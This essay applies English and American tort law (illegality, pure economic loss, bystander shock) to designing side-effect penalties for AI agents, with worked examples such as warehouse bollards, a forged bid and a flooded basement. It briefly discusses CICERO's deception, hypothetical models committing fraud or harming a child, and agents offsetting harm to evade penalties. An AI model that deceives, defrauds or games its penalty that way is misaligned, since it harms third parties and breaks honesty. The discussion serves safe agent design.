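Revill won because the law limits the force a householder may use, and Newbery exceeded the limit. Causation alone doesn't explain the result, since Revill would not have been shot if he had stayed at home, and any burglar can foresee that a householder may react violently. A court has no similar limit to apply between two thieves in a getaway van, and the judges in these cases did not want to invent one.

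### Killings during mental illness

The UK Supreme Court's *Lewis-Ranwell (Respondent) v G4S Health Services (UK) Ltd and others (Appellants)* (2026) reviews three decades of rulings on the illegality defence. In one of these, *Gray v Thames Trains* (2009), a man developed post-traumatic stress disorder after a rail crash for which the defendants admitted negligence. While ill, he stabbed a pedestrian to death and pleaded guilty to manslaughter on grounds of diminished responsibility. The House of Lords refused him damages for his detention, the earnings he lost after the killing, and his feelings of guilt. Lord Hoffmann gave a narrow rule, that nobody can recover damages for the consequences of a criminal sentence, and a wider one, that nobody can recover damages for the consequences of their own crime.

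*Patel v Mirza* (2016) set the present test. One man had given another money to bet on a share price using inside information, which never arrived, and wanted his money back. All nine judges ordered its return. The majority abandoned an older rule under which a claimant lost if he had to rely on his own illegality to make his case. A court must now consider:

1. the purpose of the law that the claimant broke, and whether refusing the claim would serve it;
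2. any other public policy that a refusal would weaken;
3. whether a refusal would be proportionate, given the seriousness of the wrong, whether it was intentional, how central it was to the claim, and how the two sides compare in blame.

The overall question is whether allowing the claim would make the law contradict itself. In *Grondona v Stoffel* (2020), a woman who had obtained a mortgage by fraud could still sue the solicitors who carelessly failed to register her purchase.

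The claimant in *Henderson v Dorset Healthcare* (2020) had schizophrenia and killed her mother during a psychotic episode. The health trust treating her admitted that it had been negligent, and the sentencing judge had said that nobody suggested she bore a significant degree of responsibility. Her claim still failed, because she had pleaded guilty to manslaughter and another court could not treat the trust as responsible for her crime.

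In February 2019, police in Devon arrested Alexander Lewis-Ranwell twice in two days and released him both times, although he was behaving violently and seemed very unwell. Hours after the second release, he killed three elderly men under the delusion that they were paedophiles. A jury found him not guilty by reason of insanity and sent the judge a note expressing concern about mental-health care in the county. He sued the police and three bodies involved in his care for failing to assess him properly.

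The High Court and a majority of the Court of Appeal let the claim proceed. Lord Justice Underhill thought that humane and fair-minded people would see Lewis-Ranwell as a victim too. The UK Supreme Court unanimously struck out the negligence claim against the three care bodies, which had raised the illegality defence. The criminal court had ordered his detention to protect the public, so compensating him for it would be inconsistent with that order. He was also personally liable to the dead men's families, who probably had no claim against the people who had released him. In *Tarasoff*, by contrast, the therapists did owe care to their patient's victim.

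The ruling removes one possible explanation of the defence, that bad people forfeit protection, since Lewis-Ranwell did not know that what he was doing was wrong. The University of Kent's *Acquitted but Denied* describes a new rule from the court, under which an act can trigger the defence without criminal responsibility if it engages the public interest, as an unlawful killing does.

### The American rules

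In *Barker v. Kallash* (1984), a boy of nearly 15 was hurt when a pipe bomb he was making exploded. He sued, among others, a nine-year-old who had allegedly sold the firecrackers that supplied the powder. New York's highest court held that a plaintiff cannot recover if his injury is the direct result of his own serious violation of the law. This bar does not cover plaintiffs who broke a rule regulating a lawful activity. The court gave the example of a burglar hurt by a missing stair, who could not recover damages.

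Some legislatures have written similar bars into statute. Under section 847 of the California Civil Code, a landowner is not liable to someone injured on the property while committing one of a list of serious felonies, including burglary. Section 3333.3 bars negligence claims for injuries caused by the plaintiff's commission of any felony or immediate flight from it. Both sections apply only if the felony helped cause the injury and the plaintiff was convicted of it. Section 847 also leaves landowners liable for wilful, wanton or criminal conduct.

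When no bar applies, most states use comparative fault, which divides responsibility by percentage. California and New York reduce the award by the plaintiff's share of the fault, however large. Most other states refuse any award once that share reaches half or, in some of them, exceeds it. Revill, who bore two thirds of the blame, would have received a third of his damages under the California rule and nothing under the more common one. A few states still reject a claim if the plaintiff was at fault at all.

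American courts have also disagreed about whether the illegality bar applies to plaintiffs with severe mental illness. A Michigan court applied it to a man found not guilty of murder by reason of insanity. An Illinois court refused to apply it to a woman found guilty of murder but mentally ill, reasoning that society cannot hold insane people to the same moral standard.

### How far the pattern goes

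In most of these cases, the result depends on how closely the wrong is linked to the injury and on whether denying the whole claim would be out of proportion to the wrong. The English courts ignore trivial offences, but Elias thought the theft of the ladders was serious enough to count because it carried a maximum sentence of seven years. A court can also reject only part of a claim. When a Scottish patient sued over his discharge from hospital, the court struck out the losses that resulted from his own crimes and let the rest go to trial.

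But the no-duty rulings don't fit this pattern well. *Ashton* followed an Australian decision, *Smith v Jenkins* (1970), in which some of the judges reasoned that joint criminals commit a single wrong for which each is fully responsible. On that reasoning, the court has nothing to weigh, and no duty exists however minor the theft. Elias rejected this approach as too broad, and Australian courts had already narrowed it. However, in a New Zealand case much like *Lewis-Ranwell*, the High Court struck out the claim on the ground that no duty existed.

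The felony statutes require a causal link but not proportion, so a burglar left paralysed by a rotten floor gets no more than one who sprains an ankle. California's section 3333.3 would probably have defeated Revill's negligence claim if his offence had counted as a felony, since the attempted break-in helped to cause the shooting. A designer could cite that section as legal precedent for a side-effect penalty that ignores harm to burglars.

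### Three designs for a wrongdoer

Most of the reasons for refusing compensation do not apply to an agent's side-effect penalty. Lord Mansfield explained in 1775 that a court turns such a claimant away because it will not help him, not for the defendant's sake. The judges in *Lewis-Ranwell* were concerned with contradictions between criminal and civil law, public confidence and the use of public money. An agent that avoids injuring a thief does not contradict a criminal court or pay the thief anything. Refusing compensation also does not permit careless driving. The drivers in *Ashton* and *Joyce* pleaded guilty to dangerous driving, although their passengers could not sue them.

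Suppose an agent controls the exit from a warehouse yard, and a van carrying stolen goods worth 60 speeds towards the gate. The agent can raise bollards, which would save the goods but has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a crash that counts as a loss of 1,000 to the driver. It can send the van's number plate to the police at a cost of 1, and they will recover the goods half the time. Or it can do nothing. The bollards pass the test for traps, because they would work just as well if nobody got hurt.

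The designer could drop wrongdoers from the penalty, lower their weight, or count their bodily safety in full but ignore their loss of the stolen goods. The table sets the lower weight at one third, the share of his damages that Revill kept. The last row counts everything, including the thief's loss of the goods. Each cell gives the expected cost of raising the bollards, calling the police and doing nothing, in that order. The right-hand column assumes a 20 per cent chance that the driver is innocent, in which case the van holds no stolen goods and the driver has full weight.

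| Treatment of a thief | Agent is certain | Agent is 80 per cent sure |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped from the penalty | 0, 31, 60 | 20, 25, 48 |
| Weight of one third | 53, 41, 60 | 63, 33, 48 |
| Full weight on safety, none on stolen goods | 100, 31, 60 | 100, 25, 48 |
| Full weight on everything | 160, 61, 60 | 148, 49, 48 |

If the designer drops thieves from the penalty, the agent raises the bollards even when it is only 80 per cent sure that the person is a thief. Millett's objection applies, since nothing in the agent's reward limits the force it uses. The agent would raise the bollards just as readily to save goods worth 1, if doing so reduced its reward no more than any other measure would.

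The agent calls the police if the weight is one third, but it would raise the bollards against a known thief if the weight were below about 0.24. The law does not give designers a way to choose the weight. The one third in Revill's case came from dividing the blame for one injury. Beldam would have halved Pitts's damages, and another judge might have chosen a different fraction in either case.

An agent whose penalty counts every loss does nothing, because it treats the theft as a transfer from the warehouse to the thief. Leaving the thief's loss of the stolen goods out of the penalty corrects this. Evans drew the same distinction between the fruits of a crime and an injury, and it also fits the test in *Patel*. The law against theft exists to protect people's belongings, and recovering the goods serves that purpose whether or not the thief gets hurt. Other policies, above all the protection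 of life, count against using the bollards, and a 1 in 10 chance of severe injury is out of proportion to goods worth 60.

Suppose the driver is an employee who panicked when the alarm rang. Raising the bollards exposes him to an expected loss of 100 and saves nothing. An agent that gives no weight to thieves' safety raises them if it is 80 per cent sure he is a thief. An agent that gives thieves a third of the normal weight calls the police, but it would raise the bollards if the weight were 0.2 and it were certain he was a thief. An agent that gives full weight to everyone's safety calls the police, and the employee has to explain himself to them.

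The design that protects safety needs an exception for attacks in progress. Suppose a man is about to cause a victim a loss of 100, and the only way to stop him would cause him a loss of 150. An agent that weighs the two losses equally stands by. The common law allows reasonable force in defence of people, so the designer could count the attacker's injuries at, say, half their size while the attack lasts. The exception should depend on what the man is doing at that moment, not on whether he has committed a crime, and should end when he gives up or runs away.

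### Acting on a guess

A court usually decides whether someone was a wrongdoer years after the event, with witnesses and a chance to appeal. The judge in *Joyce* held a two-day trial before concluding that the two men had stolen the ladders together. He relied on one witness who had followed the van and another who saw the uncle hide the ladders in an alley. Revill had pleaded guilty by the time he sued, and the California statutes require a conviction.

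When a court rules on a claim before hearing the evidence, it generally assumes that the claimant's account is true, as the Supreme Court did in *Lewis-Ranwell*. An agent at a gate has a few seconds to decide, without the driver's account or anyone to argue the driver's side. An appeal court can reverse an award of damages, but the agent cannot undo a crash.

First appearances can mislead an agent about who was doing wrong. In April 2017, a 15-year-old boy was riding on a stolen motorbike behind his 16-year-old uncle when they went through a red light and hit a car. Neither wore a helmet. An agent watching the junction might well have classed both as thieves. But after a High Court hearing in December 2024, the judge found that the boy had not known about the theft and held the bike's insurer liable to him, according to Scottish Legal News' *High court judge finds insurer of stolen motorbike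 liable in personal injury*.

The agent's guess about guilt matters more if the designer drops thieves from the penalty. The agent at the gate then raises the bollards whenever it is more than about 76 per cent sure of guilt. An overconfident agent might put the chance of guilt at 90 per cent when it is really 60 per cent. It would raise the bollards because it calculates an expected cost of 10, against 28 for calling the police, when the true figures are 40 and 19. If the designer gives full weight to everyone's safety, the agent never raises the bollards in this example, and it calls the police at any probability of guilt above about 3 per cent.

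The agent's guess about whether the driver is a thief still matters for smaller harms. A police stop is a real loss to an innocent driver, but for a thief it is a lawful consequence of crime, and under Lord Hoffmann's narrow rule a court would not compensate him for the criminal sentence that followed. If stopping an innocent driver counts as a harm of 5 and the police find the van half the time, the agent should report the van only if it thinks theft is more than about 11 per cent likely. If it is wrong, an innocent driver has an awkward conversation with the police.

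## Economic loss, emotional harm and open-ended liability

An agent that protects a thief's safety but ignores his loss of the stolen goods distinguishes between kinds of loss. Courts do too, even when the plaintiff has done nothing wrong. A careless driver who breaks a shopkeeper's leg must normally pay for the injury and the income she loses while it heals. If he hits a lamp post instead, and the closed road keeps her customers away for a week, she will usually get nothing. Lawyers call her lost sales pure economic loss because they do not result from injury to her person or property. Courts are almost as cautious about compensating shock and grief.

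### A cut cable and a false balance sheet

In June 1969, contractors digging up a road carelessly cut the cable that supplied a stainless-steel factory in Birmingham. The power was off for 14 hours. Workers had to pour half-melted steel out of the furnace before it solidified, which reduced its value by £368. The factory also lost a £400 profit on that melt and £1,767 on four more that it never started. The trial judge awarded all three sums. In *Spartan Steel and Alloys Ltd. v Martin & Co (Contractors) Ltd* (1972), the Court of Appeal allowed only the first two, £768 in total. Lord Denning's judgment excluded the £1,767 because it did not result from the physical damage.

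Lord Denning thought that courts draw this line as a matter of policy, whether they call it a limit on duty or a limit on damages. Electricity boards did not have to pay for such losses, so he saw no reason why contractors should. Most people put up with power cuts, and some buy insurance or a standby supply. He also feared endless claims that nobody could check, since a factory could blame the cut for a machine that would have stood idle anyway. He thought many people could each bear a small loss more easily than one contractor could bear the total. Lord Justice Edmund Davies dissented because he thought the £1,767 loss was as direct and foreseeable as the £400 loss. He accepted that such damages might ruin a defendant, but argued that damages for physical harm might too.

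The best-known warning about open-ended liability comes from Cardozo's opinion in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931). A rubber importer was insolvent, but its accountants certified that it had a net worth of over $1 million. One of the importer's employees had added about $707,000 of invented sales to the books. The accountants supplied 32 certified copies of the balance sheet, knowing that the importer would show them to banks and other lenders. Ultramares relied on one and lent money that it never recovered. A jury awarded it $187,576 for the accountants' negligence.

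New York's highest court rejected the negligence claim. Cardozo wrote that a careless slip might otherwise leave accountants owing unknown sums, for an unknown period, to "an indeterminate class" of people. He distinguished an earlier case in which public weighers had given a buyer of beans a certificate with the wrong weight. That buyer could sue because informing him was the whole purpose of the weighing. The accountants did, however, owe a duty not to defraud any lender who saw their certificate, and a person commits fraud by claiming knowledge that he does not have.

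New Jersey's highest court went further than either of these decisions in *People Exp. Airlines, Inc. v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), in an opinion by Justice Handler. A chemical escaped from a railway tank car in Port Newark and caught fire. The authorities evacuated everyone within a mile, including an airline's staff, who could not use their terminal for 12 hours. None of the airline's property burned, but it lost flights and bookings. The court held that a defendant has a duty to take care to avoid causing economic loss to particular plaintiffs, or to an "identifiable class" of them, whom it has reason to know its conduct is likely to harm.

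An identifiable class is narrower than a foreseeable one. Handler excluded drivers delayed on a nearby highway, because they would be there by chance and nobody could predict what each of them would lose. The airline, however, was next door, and some of the defendants had apparently helped prepare an emergency plan for evacuating the area. Handler criticised the older rule because it "capriciously showers compensation along the path of physical destruction". He also cited many exceptions that courts had already made, including those for fishermen after an oil spill and for people who lose an inheritance through a lawyer's mistake. The older rule is still the general one in the United States.

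### Shock and grief

American courts once allowed people to recover for shock only if the accident had hit them or, later, had put them in danger. The California Supreme Court abandoned this "zone of danger" rule in *Dillon v. Legg* (1968), in which a driver killed a young girl while her mother and sister watched. The lower court had dismissed the mother's claim but not the sister's, because the sister had been a few yards closer to the car. The Supreme Court held that the mother could also sue. It listed three factors for judging whether a bystander's shock was foreseeable: whether she was near the accident, whether she saw or heard it herself, and whether she was closely related to the victim.

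English courts apply stricter requirements. In *Alcock v Chief Constable of South Yorkshire Police* (1991), relatives who developed psychiatric illnesses after the 1989 crush at Hillsborough football stadium, which killed 97 people, sued the police. The House of Lords required a close tie of love and affection with the victim, presence at the accident or its immediate aftermath, direct perception of it, and an illness caused by sudden shock. Every claim that reached the Lords failed. Some relatives had watched on television, and one man who was in the stadium and lost two brothers had not proved how close he was to them.

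In *Paul and another v Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust* (2024), the UK Supreme Court rejected, by six votes to one, claims by relatives who had seen a family member die, or had arrived soon afterwards, after doctors allegedly failed to treat an illness. To succeed, a bystander must now witness an accident or its immediate aftermath. The majority defined an accident as an unexpected event that injures someone "by violent external means", according to Devereux Chambers' *Supreme Court hand down Judgment in Secondary Victim Case*. A heart attack caused by an untreated disease does not qualify. But the majority dropped the requirement of a sudden shock, which makes claims after road accidents somewhat easier.

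According to Clarke Willmott's *Case study Paul, Polmear and Purchase*, the court thought that relatives could not yet expect doctors to shield them from seeing a loved one die. Lord Burrows dissented and would have allowed the claims as a principled development of the law. In *Accidents, Crises, and Events in the Supreme Court*, Leitch argues that the earlier cases did not require an accident and that the word "accident" is less clear than the majority believed.

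### Which of the courts' reasons apply to an agent

An agent that plans in advance and pays no damages can do without some of the courts' reasons for these limits.

The fear of a flood of claims matters little for an agent, because it can use a single estimate for everyone connected to a cable instead of hearing claims one at a time. Suppose an excavating robot can remove a 1 in 100 chance of cutting the cable in *Spartan Steel* by spending £15 to locate it exactly. If the penalty covers only the losses that the court allowed, the expected loss is £7.68 and the robot digs without checking. If it covers all three sums, the expected loss is £25.35 and the robot checks. Nobody could list the delayed drivers in New Jersey in advance, but an average is enough, and an agent could use traffic records to estimate roughly how many people an evacuation would delay.

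Crushing damages matter even less, since an agent cannot go bankrupt. Cardozo thought the risk to accountants so extreme that he doubted whether a duty could exist. But the precaution in *Ultramares* was cheap. Seventeen invoices were supposed to support the invented sales, and their missing shipping and order numbers would have shown at a glance that they were fake. If an auditing agent could check them for $100, the check would be worthwhile if it had more than about a 1 in 1,900 chance of preventing a loss the size of the jury's award. The agent could decide this without knowing who would receive the 32 copies.

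Proof is still difficult for an agent, but less so, because it only has to establish what such factories lose on average, not what a particular factory lost. If the designer asks people how much they stand to lose, they have a reason to exaggerate, as Lord Denning feared claimants would, so production records are a safer source than a questionnaire.

The figures may also overstate economic losses, because some are later recovered or offset by someone else's gain. A factory may make up for lost work the next day, and a traveller who cannot reach one airline may book with another. If the evacuation costs People Express 100 in profit and its competitors pick up 70 of that, the airlines together lose only 30. A formula that counts losses but not gains records the full 100. The designer should therefore use a lower figure for economic losses that are likely to be somebody else's gain.

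Contracts provide another reason for restraint. EBSCO's *Ultramares Case Establishes Liability for Auditors* quotes Cardozo describing an accountant's liability for an honest mistake as "bounded by the contract". People can agree in advance who will bear a loss and adjust the price to match. For example, a factory might pay less for electricity by agreeing that the supplier may cut it off when demand is high. If an agent managing the grid counted those cuts as losses, it might instead black out customers who had paid for a secure supply. The penalty should exclude losses that a person has agreed to bear, but the agreement does not bind outsiders.

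Including emotional harm in the penalty raises a problem that courts do not face. Suppose an injury counts as a loss of 1,000 to the victim and 100 to each close relative. If a delivery robot cannot avoid hitting one of two pedestrians, it will hit the one with fewer close relatives. To prevent this, the designer could add the same average amount for grief to every injury. The penalty would then be the same whether relatives see the accident or hear about it by telephone, as it should be, because the same precautions protect them in either case. Similarly, when an agent reads heart scans, protecting a patient's children from seeing him collapse requires no precaution beyond the diagnosis that would save his life.

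### Why winning a fair bid should cost nothing

Of the reasons for limiting liability for economic loss, the need to allow ordinary competition is the one that applies fully to an AI agent. A baker who opens a better shop may ruin the baker across the road, and can easily foresee it. Taken literally, Lord Atkin's neighbour test would give her a duty of care to her rival. But he has no right to his customers, who may buy bread where they like, and his loss is largely a gain to her and the customers. If traders had to protect one another's sales, customers would face higher prices and worse bread.

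A competitor can be liable, however, for interfering with something the other side is entitled to. Handler cites *Lumley v. Gye* (1853), in which a man induced an opera singer to break her contract with a theatre and had to pay for the theatre's lost profits. The theatre had a right to her performance, whereas a company bidding for work can only hope to get it.

A penalty on every drop in anyone's value function ignores this difference. Suppose an agent can bid on its firm's behalf for a contract worth 50 to whoever wins it. Preparing a bid costs 1, and a rival will win if the agent does nothing. An honest bid has a 40 per cent chance of winning, and a bid with a forged safety record is certain to win. The table gives the agent's total score, without discounting, when the rival's loss has a weight of 1.

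| Rival's losses that count | No bid | Honest bid | Forged bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, compared with inaction | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| None | 0 | 19 | 49 |
| Only those beyond what an honest bid would cause | 0 | 19 | 19 |

If every loss counts, the agent never bids, because the rival loses whatever the agent's firm gains and preparing the bid costs 1. The client may save money by having another bidder, but the formula counts that saving only if the client's β is above zero.

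The obvious remedy is to restrict the value functions by type of loss. A person's expected future reward is a sum, so a designer can split it into parts, such as bodily safety, property, rights under existing contracts and future business, and leave out future business. The agent can then bid, but it has no reason to bid honestly. Leaving out future business also brings back the rule in *Spartan Steel*, because the four melts the factory never started were future business too.

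It is better to keep future business in the value function and, for that part, replace the inaction baseline with the state that lawful competition would have produced. The penalty then leaves out the rival's loss to an honest bid. It still counts the factory's lost melts in full, because competing lawfully does not involve cutting a cable.

Even then, the agent in the table gains nothing by being honest. Forging the record takes 30 from the rival and gives 30 to the agent's firm, so these cancel out. The client's loss from hiring an unsafe firm would make honesty the better choice, but only if the agent predicted that loss. The designer therefore needs a rule against deceit that is separate from the sum, like the rule against traps. Cardozo similarly kept fraud apart from negligence, so the limit on the accountants' liability for mistakes did not protect them if they had lied.

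Many emotional losses also come from choices that people are free to make. An agent that rejects a job applicant on its company's behalf will disappoint her, and penalising that disappointment would favour whichever applicant was likely to be most upset. The penalty should exclude it for the same reason it excludes the rival's lost contract, but should count her distress if the agent insulted or threatened her.

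### When a model behaves like a wrongdoer

American law leaves a gap when an AI model causes economic or emotional harm in a way that would be a serious wrong if a person did it. In one example from Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a user tells a model to keep an online business profitable, and the model defrauds a stranger to do so. The developer may have been careless in testing the model, but the stranger has suffered pure economic loss and has no special relationship with the developer. In another example, a model has sexualised conversations with a child, who suffers severe distress. The child has not witnessed the death of a relative or been in physical danger, so the exceptions for emotional harm probably do not apply.

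Ramakrishnan compares the fraud to a famous stock trader carelessly letting his parrot escape. The parrot repeats remarks about the markets, and someone invests because of them and loses money. The trader plainly owes that person nothing. The current rule on pure economic loss treats the developer's case the same way, though most people would see the two as entirely different.

A general duty to avoid economic or emotional loss would be too broad. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in 2025, some users described feelings close to bereavement, and such a duty might have made the company liable for their distress. A general duty not to enable fraud would also be too broad, since it could make a coding teacher liable if a pupil later used those skills to cheat people.

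Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a narrower duty. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that behave in ways that would be crimes or intentional torts, such as fraud, if a comparable human did the same. His main reason is that the developer made the agent, including its tendency to do wrong. He adds that victims often depend on the developer's care, and that many developers have promised governments to guard against such behaviour. Governments may have held back from regulating partly because of those promises. In a related 2023 case, New York's highest court allowed a negligence claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider, because the bank knew or should have known that he was likely to do so.

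One possible objection is Cardozo's worry about liability to an indeterminate class, since a single model may deal with millions of people. The proposal limits this liability by requiring serious misconduct, and Ramakrishnan is more hesitant about extending it to victims who had no good reason to believe what the model told them. A more serious objection is that liability discourages developers from looking for problems. A developer that tests its model and finds a tendency to defraud has produced evidence that a plaintiff can use against it. Outsiders depend heavily on developers to discover such risks, so a wider duty could leave everyone knowing less about them.

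Ramakrishnan makes this point about every form of liability for damages, and concludes that governments also need to regulate developers before harm occurs. He suggests that legislatures could impose extra penalties on developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm. His proposal to let juries infer carelessness from a model's clear malfunction might also help, because a developer could no longer defeat a claim just by having no test results. But these measures reduce the problem without removing it, because a bad test result would still strengthen the plaintiff's case. The objection is much weaker against a side-effect penalty, because a designer can extend the penalty to victims of fraud without creating a new ground for suing anyone.

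### False beliefs

Fraud harms people through their beliefs, which the value functions considered so far do not represent. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends the penalty to changes in people's knowledge and beliefs. A robot can create a false belief by saying something untrue, by doing something that observers misread, or by secretly changing the world so that an old belief becomes false. It can also cause ignorance by moving things to unknown places. Even a true belief can be harmful, for example if a virtual assistant tells someone that a shopping centre is open but not that going there is dangerous.

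The method replaces a person's value function V(s), the value of a state, with V(h, s), where h is everything the person has observed. Two people in identical kitchens can then have different prospects if only one of them knows that the floor is wet.

The experiments used a simulated kitchen in which a person arrived after a robot had finished cooking. In one test the floor was wet, and the only clue was a warning sign in the middle of the room. A robot that ignored the person knocked the sign over, and the person slipped and lost 10. A robot that assumed the person could see everything also knocked it over, since someone who can see a wet floor does not need a sign. The robot that allowed for the person's limited knowledge walked around the sign and lost 2 itself. It gave the person a weight of 4.01, but any weight above 0.2 would have justified the detour.

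In another test, the robot had to fetch utensils and dishes from two cupboards and could leave them in either one. The robot that allowed for the person's limited knowledge used 4 units of effort to put everything back where the person expected it. The robot that ignored the person left everything in one cupboard. A person who wanted the dishes then had to use 7 units of effort, and a person who would look in only one cupboard never finished their task.

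The experimenters wrote the possible human policies by hand, so the tests do not show how a robot would learn what real people believe. The method also penalises a false belief only if it leads the person to do worse. It would count the money a lender lost by trusting a false balance sheet, but not a lie that nobody acted on. Tort law has much the same limit, since a plaintiff suing for deceit must show that she relied on the lie. A designer who regards being deceived as a loss in itself would need to model people's beliefs explicitly, which Klassen and colleagues list as an open research problem.

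## A penalty built from the tort rules, tested on one example

Once a designer has decided which losses count, the separate choices combine into a single penalty. A small invented example shows how an agent with that penalty would act, and how it would act differently under simpler penalties.

### The rule in five steps

Before scoring any plan, the agent discards plans that work by injuring or deceiving someone. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) suggests one way to build in such a ban. Meta trained CICERO, a model that plays the board game Diplomacy, to be honest, but the rewards for winning seem to have outweighed that training. Boeglin thinks CICERO might have stayed honest if winning through deception had earned no reward. Courts do something similar when they make wrongdoers give up everything they gained from the wrong.

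The agent then scores the remaining plans in five steps:

1. Predict who may be affected. List people by role, including those who are probably absent or have no right to be there, and estimate each one's chance of harm and possible loss.
2. Choose the baseline. Compare each person's prospects with what they would have been if the agent had done nothing from the start and everyone else had acted lawfully and with reasonable care.
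3. Restrict the losses. Leave out stolen goods, anything a trespasser could get only by trespassing, losses a person has agreed to bear, and business lost to fair competition.
4. Set the weights. Start everyone's physical safety at 1, and never let a weight fall below zero. Lower it only for an attacker while the attack lasts.
5. Add credit for help. Count gains in full for people in a special relationship, within the limits of that relationship, and at a small fraction for strangers.

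In symbols, the agent maximises

α₁·r₁ + γ · Σᵢ αᵢ · Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ) · (min(Vᵢⱼ(s′), Vᵢⱼ(b)) + βᵢ · max(0, Vᵢⱼ(s′) − Vᵢⱼ(b)))

The steps set P, b, the contents of each V, α and β, in that order. No experiment has tested the whole formula, so the example below shows only which action scores best under it.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that an agent penalised only for losses might still cause harm and do just enough good to cancel it. For example, an agent could flood a neighbour's shed, a loss of 5, and then clear snow from her path, a gain of 5. Her total prospects would be unchanged, so the agent would escape any penalty. A designer can prevent this by comparing each part of the neighbour's value function with the baseline separately. If gains to strangers count at a tenth of their value, the agent then loses 5 for the shed and gains only 0.5 for the path.

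### A flooded pipe

A software agent manages an old apartment building for its landlord. One winter night, a pipe in the heating system floods. The agent can drain it by opening a valve, which sends hot water across the basement floor to a drain. If the agent drains the pipe immediately, it earns 10. If it first turns on the basement lights, sounds a buzzer and looks through a camera, it earns 8. If it leaves the pipe alone, it earns 0, and the landlord hires a contractor who drains the pipe in person and would see anyone in the basement.

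The tenants would lose their heating for an hour, and the contractor would lose the job. Someone might be sleeping in the basement without permission, and thieves have taken copper pipe from the building before. The agent puts the chance that someone is sleeping there at 1 in 100 and the loss from a scalding at 500, so the expected loss is 5. It uses the same figures for a thief. The check misses one person in 25, so it reduces each expected loss to 0.2.

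| Person | Expected loss if the agent drains at once | Expected loss if it checks first |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 1 | 1 |
| Person sleeping in the basement | 5 | 0.2 |
| Pipe thief | 5 | 0.2 |
| Rival contractor | 12 | 12 |

The next table subtracts these losses from the reward under three penalties.

| Penalty | Drain at once | Check first | Leave the pipe | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
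| Protects only the landlord and tenants | 9 | 7 | 0 | Drains at once |
| Counts every loss equally | −13 | −5.4 | 0 | Leaves the pipe |
| Combined tort rule | −1 | 6.6 | 0 | Checks first |

An agent whose penalty covers only harm to the landlord and tenants has no reason to look in the basement, because the check costs 2 and the penalty doesn't count harm to anyone else who might be there. It opens the valve despite about a 1 in 50 chance that somebody is in the way of the water.

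If the agent counts every loss equally, it never drains a pipe that a contractor could be paid to drain. The contractor's loss of 12 exceeds the reward of 10, so the agent would leave the pipe undrained even if it knew the basement was empty, and the landlord would probably replace the agent.

The combined rule excludes the contractor's loss, because a landlord who does a job without hiring anyone takes nothing the contractor had a right to. It includes the losses of the sleeper and the thief. The burden of checking is 2, and checking reduces other people's expected losses by 9.6, so the precaution easily satisfies B < P×L. If the camera and lights were broken, draining at once would score −1, and the agent would leave the job to the contractor.

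The result depends on the assumption in step 2 that other people take reasonable care. Suppose the contractor would open the valve without looking. The sleeper and the thief would then face the same danger whatever the agent did. If the baseline included that danger, their losses would cancel out, the scores would return to 9 and 7, and the agent would drain at once. It would risk scalding someone because the contractor would have been equally careless.

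Credit for help doesn't change the agent's choice in this version of the case, but it can in others. Suppose the job is worth only 1 to the landlord, or −1 after the check, and that water left in the pipe overnight could reach the tenants' wiring, an expected loss of 6. Without credit for preventing that loss, checking and draining scores −2.4, so the agent leaves the pipe. Landlords have a special relationship with their tenants under the Third Restatement, so the agent should count the 6 in full. This raises the score to 3.6, and the agent checks and drains. If the water threatened a neighbour's wiring instead, the agent would count only a tenth of the gain. The score would then be −1.8, and the agent would at most send the neighbour a message.

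Yao proposes a different safeguard, in which an AI agent must describe any action that is irreversible or affects third parties and get the user's explicit confirmation before taking it. The agent would therefore have to ask the landlord before opening the valve. But the landlord, woken at two in the morning, knows no more than the agent about who is in the basement and may simply agree. Confirmation would be more useful after the camera had shown someone there.

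### When only a thief is at risk

Suppose the landlord fits a strong lock to the basement door, so only someone with tools to break it could be inside. That removes the sleeper from the calculation. If w is the weight on the thief's safety, draining at once scores 9 − 5w and checking first scores 7 − 0.2w. Checking first is better when 4.8w is greater than 2, which means w is above about 0.42.

| Weight on the thief's safety | Drain at once | Check first |
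|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 |
| One third | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| One half | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 4 | 6.8 |

The threshold falls between one third, the share of his damages that Revill kept, and one half, the share that Lord Justice Beldam would have given the passenger in *Pitts*. An agent that used Revill's fraction as the thief's weight would open the valve without looking, while one that used Beldam's would check first. Neither judgment bears on whether to turn on a basement light, and that is a strong reason to keep the thief's weight at 1, as step 4 does.

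Uncertainty about who is in the basement also favours checking. Someone handling pipes there at night might be a plumber whom a tenant has called. If a thief has a weight of one third and a plumber a weight of 1, the agent checks when the chance that the person is a plumber exceeds one in eight.

The threshold also depends on the burden of the check. If turning on the lights and camera had a burden of only 0.4, a weight of 0.09 would be enough. If the burden were 5, the agent would not check for the thief's sake alone even at full weight, and under the inequality it would not have to.

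### The case for taking the rules from law

A designer could write similar steps without consulting the law. The argument for using law comes from legal alignment, a new field that studies how to design AI systems to act according to legal rules, principles and methods. Its main survey is *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026).

The survey's central argument is that law has public legitimacy. In a democracy, people can lobby legislators, comment on proposed regulations and serve on juries, and judges usually have to publish their reasons. But AI companies largely write the rules for their own systems, with little public involvement. Another of the survey's arguments is that law is more detailed. Courts have applied rules to thousands of real disputes, whereas a company's principle such as "uphold fairness" may come with only a few examples.

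O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, compare law with moral principles outside it. Law has recognised sources, such as statutes and cases, is usually more precise about what it forbids, and has procedures for settling disagreements about what a rule means. No comparable list of moral principles is almost universally recognised.

Boeglin argues that lawyers have mostly treated law as an umpire that penalises badly designed AI, when it could also be a coach. One of his examples is a robot moving boxes in an office with a vase in its path. Nobody has told it to avoid the vase, but contracts contain an implied term of reasonableness, and years of litigation show what that term requires. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) claims more generally that law and AI alignment "have the same shape", so methods from one may work in the other.

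In the basement example, the law's main contribution is the list of people to protect. English and American cases give a designer reasons to include the sleeper and the thief and to leave out the contractor's lost job. A company drawing up the list on its own might forget the sleeper, and it would have a commercial reason not to look hard for people to add. Anyone who disagrees with the list can also read the judgments behind it.

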